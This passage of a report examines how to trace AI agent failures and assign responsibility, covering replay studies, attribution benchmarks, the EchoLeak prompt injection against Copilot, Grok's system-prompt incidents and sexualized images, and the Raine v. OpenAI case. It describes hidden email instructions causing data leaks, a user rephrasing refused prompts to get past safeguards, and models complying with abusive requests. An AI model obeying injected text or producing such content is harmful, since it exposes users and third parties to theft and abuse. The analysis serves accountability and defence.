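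Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether runs restored from a saved state match the original, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. With every process started from the same seed, the copies always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Restoring that position removed every difference.

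An investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who attributes an agent's behavior to its history to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the recorded runs in printed output, database changes and test result. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised the number of matches to 68.

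In 24 of the 29 runs that did not match, the first difference was in printed text about login token expiry, while the database changes and test result were the same. This would hardly matter to someone checking whether a payment went through, but it might matter in a replay with a live model, which could react to the changed text.

The investigator also has to choose where to start the replay. Suppose the stranger's email led the agent to save Mallory as a trusted payee before making the payment. If the investigator deletes the email from the conversation but keeps the saved payee, the agent may pay Mallory again. To measure the email's whole effect, the investigator has to start the replay from a point before the agent read the email.

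Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe an experiment that presents the same words under a different role, to separate the effect of a text's content from that of its apparent source. They cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which the rate at which models explicitly corrected wrong claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims appeared as text from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as the model's own thought. An investigator could similarly test whether an agent obeys the stranger's sentence less often when the deployer's software gives that sentence the right role.

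### How accurately models find the failed step

Replaying every step takes a lot of compute, so developers often ask a model to read the log and name the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. *FALAT* (2026) introduced a method that follows the dependencies between steps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete records.

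| Test | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | Best original method | 25.5% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Best original method | 8.8% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | FALAT | 46.0% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | FALAT | 29.1% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' outputs only | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full record | 30% |
| TraceElephant | Full record and replay | 33% |

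Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step. On the hand-crafted systems, FALAT identified the right agent 73% of the time. Human experts have trouble with steps too. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The TraceElephant results strongly support saving what each agent received. Adding the inputs and the description of the system improved accuracy far more than adding replay did. In those tests, the judge also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy was 26% with the full record and 28% with replay.

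High scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data it examined. In the paper's own set of failures, most agents had stopped too early, and in those cases the labeling rule put the error near the end. Replay could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

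Artificially added errors can also leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that inserts one error into each run. In one text-game agent's runs, no reasoning appeared after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The benchmark restores the simulated back office of an online shop to its state just before the original action. In five runs, it carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. Another five runs use the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

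On 62 failures, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The score measures whether a change repairs the run, and a repair may not reveal the original cause. In the mailbox case, changing the payee from Mallory to Alice would repair the payment without identifying the stranger's email as the cause.

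These benchmarks mainly test how well models diagnose failed tasks. An attack may be easier to trace than such a failure if it leaves an obvious instruction in the record, or harder if the attacker has hidden the instruction. The results are still a good reason to treat a model's reading of a log as a hypothesis to test.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can use a company's emails and files. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could make Copilot reveal private information by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install.

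Some of the five questions have good answers in the public record. The instructions came from the email's author, and the email was a cause of the disclosure. The user had not authorized the disclosure, or even asked the assistant to act on the email.

Ezell and colleagues conclude that the software around Copilot's model detected neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but the design of that software is not public. They also can't tell whether the model mistook the commands hidden in the email for the user's request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different fixes. To distinguish them and judge Microsoft's fix, investigators would need the email as Copilot processed it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documentation of the defenses before and after the fix.

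### Grok's posts in 2025

The deployer's own text can also be the cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that, according to xAI, someone had changed the system prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Logs of users' messages alone would not have revealed this cause.

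In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts on X. xAI blamed instructions added to the system and the influence of users' posts, rather than the underlying model. Investigators could test this explanation by replaying the incident and varying the instructions, the users' posts and the model separately.

| Version to run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, users' posts and model | Whether the replay reproduces the behavior |
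| Added instructions removed | Whether those instructions were necessary |
| Users' posts replaced with neutral ones | Whether the posts were necessary |
| Another model, with everything else the same | Whether the choice of model mattered |

xAI's explanation would be convincing if the antisemitic replies disappeared without the added instructions, but this would not clear the model. If another model refused to write such replies under the same instructions, the choice of model would also be a cause. Instructions, posts and model can all be necessary at once.

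Outsiders could compare Grok's public replies with the posts it was answering to see whether a user had introduced an antisemitic idea or Grok had added it, but this comparison could not establish what the hidden instructions had contributed. Even a published system prompt would not allow an exact replay, because each reply also depended on the other text that xAI's software supplied, the version of that software and the model's settings. xAI's account of the cause was plausible, but outsiders could check only part of it.

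### Privacy

The records needed for an investigation may include private emails, bank details and confidential files. Keeping them creates a new target for thieves and exposes people who never used the agent, such as Alice. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose redacted logs for ordinary incident reports, with fuller records available to investigators on request.

Limiting retention reduces the exposure. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. But records of an attack that no guardrail detects will be among the first deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account, even if nobody has reported a problem.

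Deployers can also store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. If Alice still has her invoice, an investigator can calculate its hash and compare it with the stored one to check whether the agent read the same version. Liu and Lu did this for a single test email address, which they left out of their paper while reporting that its hash was the same in both runs. The table of labels in Yun and colleagues' study is also a compact record, since it links a citation to a document without containing the document's text.

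Neither record is enough for a replay. If nobody kept the stranger's email, its hash can't restore the words, and changing a single character produces a different hash. A hash can also reveal a short value. Someone who obtained the hash of a ten-digit account number could find the number by having a computer try all ten billion possibilities, unless the deployer had used a secret key to compute the hash.

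Access controls let a deployer keep the full text but limit who can read it. This protects users better than a widely shared log, but the public must then rely on the few people with access. Ezell and colleagues propose releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on incident trends, and giving outside investigators secure access to the system in serious cases. In the Grok case, such access would have let people outside xAI test whether the added instructions caused the incident.

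## Who answers for a violation: user, third party, deployer or model developer

Knowing where a violation came from does not settle who has to answer for it. Companies and their critics often skip that question and go by the checkpoint, blaming the user if a guardrail flagged the input and the model if it flagged the output. Either conclusion may be right, but the guardrail's log is not enough evidence on its own.

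### From a flagged input to a user at fault

The argument about inputs has four premises.

1. A guardrail flagged text on its way into the model.
2. The user wrote that text.
3. The user meant what the guardrail detected.
4. By sending it, the user broke a rule.

A log entry that attributes a guardrail trigger to user input shows only that the flagged text was in the user's message. It doesn't show that the user wrote the text, which may have come from a pasted email, a link or a document that the deployer's code fetched and inserted. Nor does it show that the user broke a rule, since an inaccurate classifier can flag someone who asks how to kill a Python process.

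A guardrail can fire when no one has done anything wrong, because guardrails detect risks as well as offenses. A self-harm classifier that fires on a message from a person in distress has worked correctly, and that person has broken no rule. Providers' rules can also be broad. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which now covers the chatbot Grok, prohibits "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Taken literally, this could include a user who pastes a stranger's email without noticing the instruction in it, although a sensible reading would require intent.

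A run of similar attempts is much stronger evidence of a user's intent than a single trigger. In July 2026 Grok's maker, long known as xAI, sued a user, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and kept altering the prompts Grok refused in order to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. If this is accurate, he learned from the refusals that his requests broke the rules, and his rewording shows that he meant to get around them. Harwood, who faces separate criminal charges, had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web reported it.

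The same record is awkward for xAI because it shows that the safeguards caught the requests at first, then failed against someone who, by xAI's own account, mostly just rephrased them.

### From a flagged output to a model at fault

An output guardrail fires on text or images that the model generated, but the model may have had very different reasons for generating them.

| Flagged output | Where the content came from | What the model did wrong |
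|---|---|---|
| A sexualized image of a real person, made on request | The user's request, the victim's photo and the model | Complied |
| A translation of a threatening letter, for the police | The letter's author | Probably nothing |
| A call to pay Mallory | The stranger's email | Obeyed text that had no authority |
| An accusation that appears in no source | The model | Made it up |

Requested content causes most public disputes. There are good reasons to hold the provider responsible for a requested image. The user's request produces nothing unless the model complies, and only the provider can change how often it complies. The provider can also see thousands of similar attempts, while a user sees only one conversation. But the user is still responsible too, because the image required both the request and the model's compliance, and assigning more blame to one party does not reduce the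 other's.

A model cannot pay damages, and saying that "the model" is at fault leaves open whether its developer or the deployer should answer. These may be different companies. In the case of the payment to Mallory, the developer could blame the deployer's setup, since prompt injection is a known weakness. The deployer could reply that the developer marketed the model for this kind of work. The outcome may depend on what the developer promised and what the deployer switched off.

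Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they count his words and the chatbot's separately and include results from OpenAI's own moderation system. Tech Policy Press quotes the figures.

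| Count in the complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring over 90% confidence | 23 |

The parents use the flags, which would usually count against the user, as evidence against OpenAI, to show what the company could have known. They say its software was detecting a crisis in real time while the chatbot continued the conversation. Fortune (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT answered their son's questions about methods and often failed to offer crisis resources.

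ChatGPT's messages are usually longer than a user's, though, which would explain part of the six-to-one ratio. A message urging someone to call a suicide hotline would also count as a mention of suicide. The quoted passage does not give the number of Adam's messages among the 377 flagged. More than half of the 377 scored 50% or less, so the number of clear warnings depends on the threshold.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame for a teenager's suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI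 also claimed he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. Futurism quotes the formal defense, which attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

If the chat history supports this, OpenAI has a serious argument about causation, because ChatGPT cannot have caused risk factors that came before it. Its misuse argument is weaker. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse clears a product's maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that runs a self-harm classifier expects some users to be suicidal. The origin of the pretext he used is also disputed. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested it.

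The family amended its complaint in October 2025. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, the complaint now alleges that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement, which changes the theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. If the family can prove this, part of the cause would be a policy decision that no conversation log contains.

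In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, filed three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco County Superior Court, where the Raines had sued. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Whether it could have known could depend heavily on what its systems detected in his messages.

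### Sexualized images made with Grok

In December 2025, X opened Grok's image generation to all its users. Anyone could tag Grok under another person's photo and ask for a change, and Grok posted the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images between late December and early January, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to depict children, according to The Next Web. xAI restricted the feature on January 8.

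KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a plaintiff in a proposed class action who posted a fully clothed photo of herself on January 2. The next day, she found that Grok had used it to generate an altered image and had posted that image publicly, all without her authorization. The photo was hers, another user asked for the change in a prompt, and Grok generated the new content.

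X initially blamed the people writing the prompts. On January 3, X's safety team warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Elon Musk wrote much the same in reply to a user who compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen. Soap Central's *We're not kidding* quotes that user's reasoning that the person holding the pen decides what it writes.

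X's strongest argument is that the user chooses the victim, supplies or selects the photo and asks for something the rules forbid. On this view, punishing that user deters others, and a tool that nobody could misuse would be useless for much legitimate editing. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* is scathing about the suit against Harwood, but its author has long argued that users should be the ones liable for what they do on a platform.

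Unlike a pen, however, Grok draws the picture and publishes it under someone else's post. The company decided which requests Grok would fulfill and where the results would appear. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that its guardrails were missing by choice. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still generated sexualized images when users stated that the subjects had not consented. Deception by users cannot explain those images, because the prompts included the reason to refuse.

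xAI's suit against Harwood also goes further than its nearest precedent. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* compares it with a 2024 case in which Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys and hacking its image service. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. If Microsoft's allegations are right, its defendants broke into the system, while Harwood used the same text box as everyone else.

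### What regulators can reach

British law leaves a gap in responsibility for images that chatbots generate. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share on X. The Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the provider must check ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offense to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. The user is therefore responsible for the request and X is responsible for the image's spread on its platform, but under these rules nobody at xAI is responsible for generating the image in the app. Britain's data-protection regulator is examining xAI's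 role, including whether Grok had adequate safeguards.

On October 14, 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to focus on the company's duties to protect people from illegal content, after X fixed a problem with age checks on pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a violation, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

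The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, whoever creates the content. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission can act on such a failure without tracing any particular image to a prompt.

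Minnesota has made the provider's responsibility even more direct by banning the tools that make such images. On September 4, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block the law, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office defended, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December.

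| Case | Whose conduct is at issue | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom investigation | X | Open; narrowed October 14, 2026 |
| European Commission investigation | X | Unresolved on December 3, 2026 |
| Minnesota's ban | Providers of the tools | Judge refused to block it, September 4, 2026 |
| Class action in California | xAI | Judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas |
| xAI's suit against Harwood | A user | Filed in July 2026 |

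Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported the ruling in the class action. The ruling concerns where and when the case will go ahead and does not decide who is liable.

### Whose content a generated image is

In the United States, the origin of an output can decide whether a court hears a claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for information that someone else provided. A service loses that protection for content it helped create or develop, and courts usually ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful.

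Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualized images of her. The Verge quotes her complaint: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI’s own creation." On this view, xAI is the author of whatever Grok produces at a user's request. A defendant could answer that the user dictated everything unlawful about the image and the software only carried out the instructions. St. Clair also argues that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed, a type of claim Baldocchi discusses in *Defective by Design*. A design claim concerns the company's own choices, so it may survive even if the user is responsible for the prompt.

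*Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors blamed Meta for advertisements that promoted a stock fraud, gives some idea of how courts may assign responsibility. Atkins (2026) reports in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* that a federal judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the ads. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage and that the ruling does not bind other courts. The ruling still suggests that an investigator would have to compare the advertiser's input with the tool's output. Meta's defense is strong if the advertiser wrote the false promise and the tool adjusted the colors, but much weaker if the tool wrote the promise.

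In 2025 a judge allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* describes the ruling from the plaintiffs' side. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide responsibility between the user's messages and the chatbot's.

A contract can assign responsibility for a violation without establishing what caused it. xAI's terms, which Techdirt quotes, require users to cover the company's losses from their use of the service, including losses from "User Content or Outputs". Between xAI and a user, that clause could make the user cover losses from an output whatever caused it. xAI relies on the clause against Harwood.

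The clause cannot bind victims who never accepted the terms. One plaintiff in the California class action, who says her father used Grok to alter childhood photos of her, is not alleged to be an X user. It is also uncertain whether the clause binds users. xAI argues that three plaintiffs accepted its terms on where to sue by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X, but their lawyers say the company has not proved what each of them saw. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that courts are inconsistent about updated terms and that much depends on the design of the screen.

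### Bans, appeals and reports of illegal images

Providers act on most triggers without going to court. In its complaint against Harwood, xAI stated that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. The arrests suggest that many of the reports were sound. But the figures don't show how many suspended users had uploaded illegal images, how many had asked Grok for them and been refused, and how many had received them from Grok. Cases in the last group would be evidence of failures by Grok as well as misconduct by users.

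Whether a report is useful can depend on whether it includes the generated material or only the upload. Another plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo taken when she was 11. According to Deepfake Watch, her complaint states that xAI sent NCMEC only one report and attached only the original, innocent photograph. Techdirt also reports an allegation that xAI did not respond when police requested the generated images and the IP address information that could have identified him. If these allegations are true, xAI's report left out the generated images, which were the evidence of the crime.

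US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about and to preserve the contents of a report for a year, but it largely lets them choose what a report contains. OpenAI reports both uploads and requests to NCMEC. A combined total measures the scale of attempted abuse fairly well, but not how often a model complied.

Appeals can correct cases where a provider wrongly blames a user. Anthropic lets people contest a ban and publishes the number of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because many wrongly banned users never appeal and some rightly banned users do. A user banned over a pasted document will struggle to contest the ban unless the provider identifies the text that triggered it. If the provider stored only a category and a timestamp, it can't check the user's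 explanation.

### Violations that the input guardrail prevented

Questions of blame also affect statistics. A deployer might count flagged outputs to measure how often a model breaks the rules, but this count leaves out many of the hardest requests because an input guardrail blocks them before the model can answer.

Suppose a product receives 10,000 requests. The input guardrail blocks 200, and the model answers the other 9,800. An output guardrail correctly flags 20 of those answers and misses no violations. The observed rate is 20 / 9,800, or 0.20%.

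Suppose the deployer runs the 200 blocked requests through the model in an isolated test system, and 60 of the answers violate the policy. The model's own rate is then (20 + 60) / 10,000, or 0.80%, four times the observed rate.

| If the model would have violated policy on | Violations in 10,000 requests | Model's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the blocked requests | 20 | 0.20% |
| 60 of them | 80 | 0.80% |
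| All of them | 220 | 2.20% |

Without the test, the log is consistent with any value in this range. Another deployer could use the same model with no input guardrail, observe a rate of 0.80% on the same traffic, and wrongly conclude that its model was worse. Counting every block as a violation by the model would also be wrong, because Mishra and colleagues found that models gave harmful answers to only a small fraction of the prompts labeled malicious.

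The deployer could test a random 50 of the 200 blocked requests instead of all of them. If 15 produced violations, the estimated violation rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Applying that interval to all 200 blocked requests gives a model rate between about 0.58% and 1.08%. The deployer must include the original documents and system prompt in the test requests and simulate any tools, because live tools might send real payments.

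Blocked requests also come in clusters. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it ten times, and one persistent person could account for a quarter of the 200. Most of those requests would not have been made if the model had complied with the first. Counting users as well as requests would show this clustering.

The 0.80% figure measures how often the model produces violations, regardless of who is responsible for them. A developer should count all 80 violations when deciding what to train against, but only those caused by injected instructions are relevant to the model's resistance to indirect prompt injection.

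System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes give results with and without guardrails. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both for prompt injections against an agent that operates a computer through its screen. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. A deployer who saw only the second figure would credit the model with protection that the safeguards provided, and so underestimate the risk of using it without them.

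### Duties to record and report the source

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules cover tools that score job applications, like the recruiter's in David C's example, but probably not an assistant that pays invoices.

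The Act does not require these logs to state who wrote a flagged passage. It specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those logs must include the input data that led to a match. A company could therefore comply with the general rule and still be unable to tell a user's words from a third party's. The amendments that introduced the nudification ban also postponed the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for most uses.

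The incident rules deal with cause more directly. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. A company that rewrote a system prompt after an incident without telling them could break this rule. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents.

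The new EU product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses, so poor records may hurt the company that kept them. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a malicious email, does not reduce the company's liability, although the injured person's own fault can. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so a user whose assistant paid Mallory would have to recover the money under a contract, payment rules or national law.
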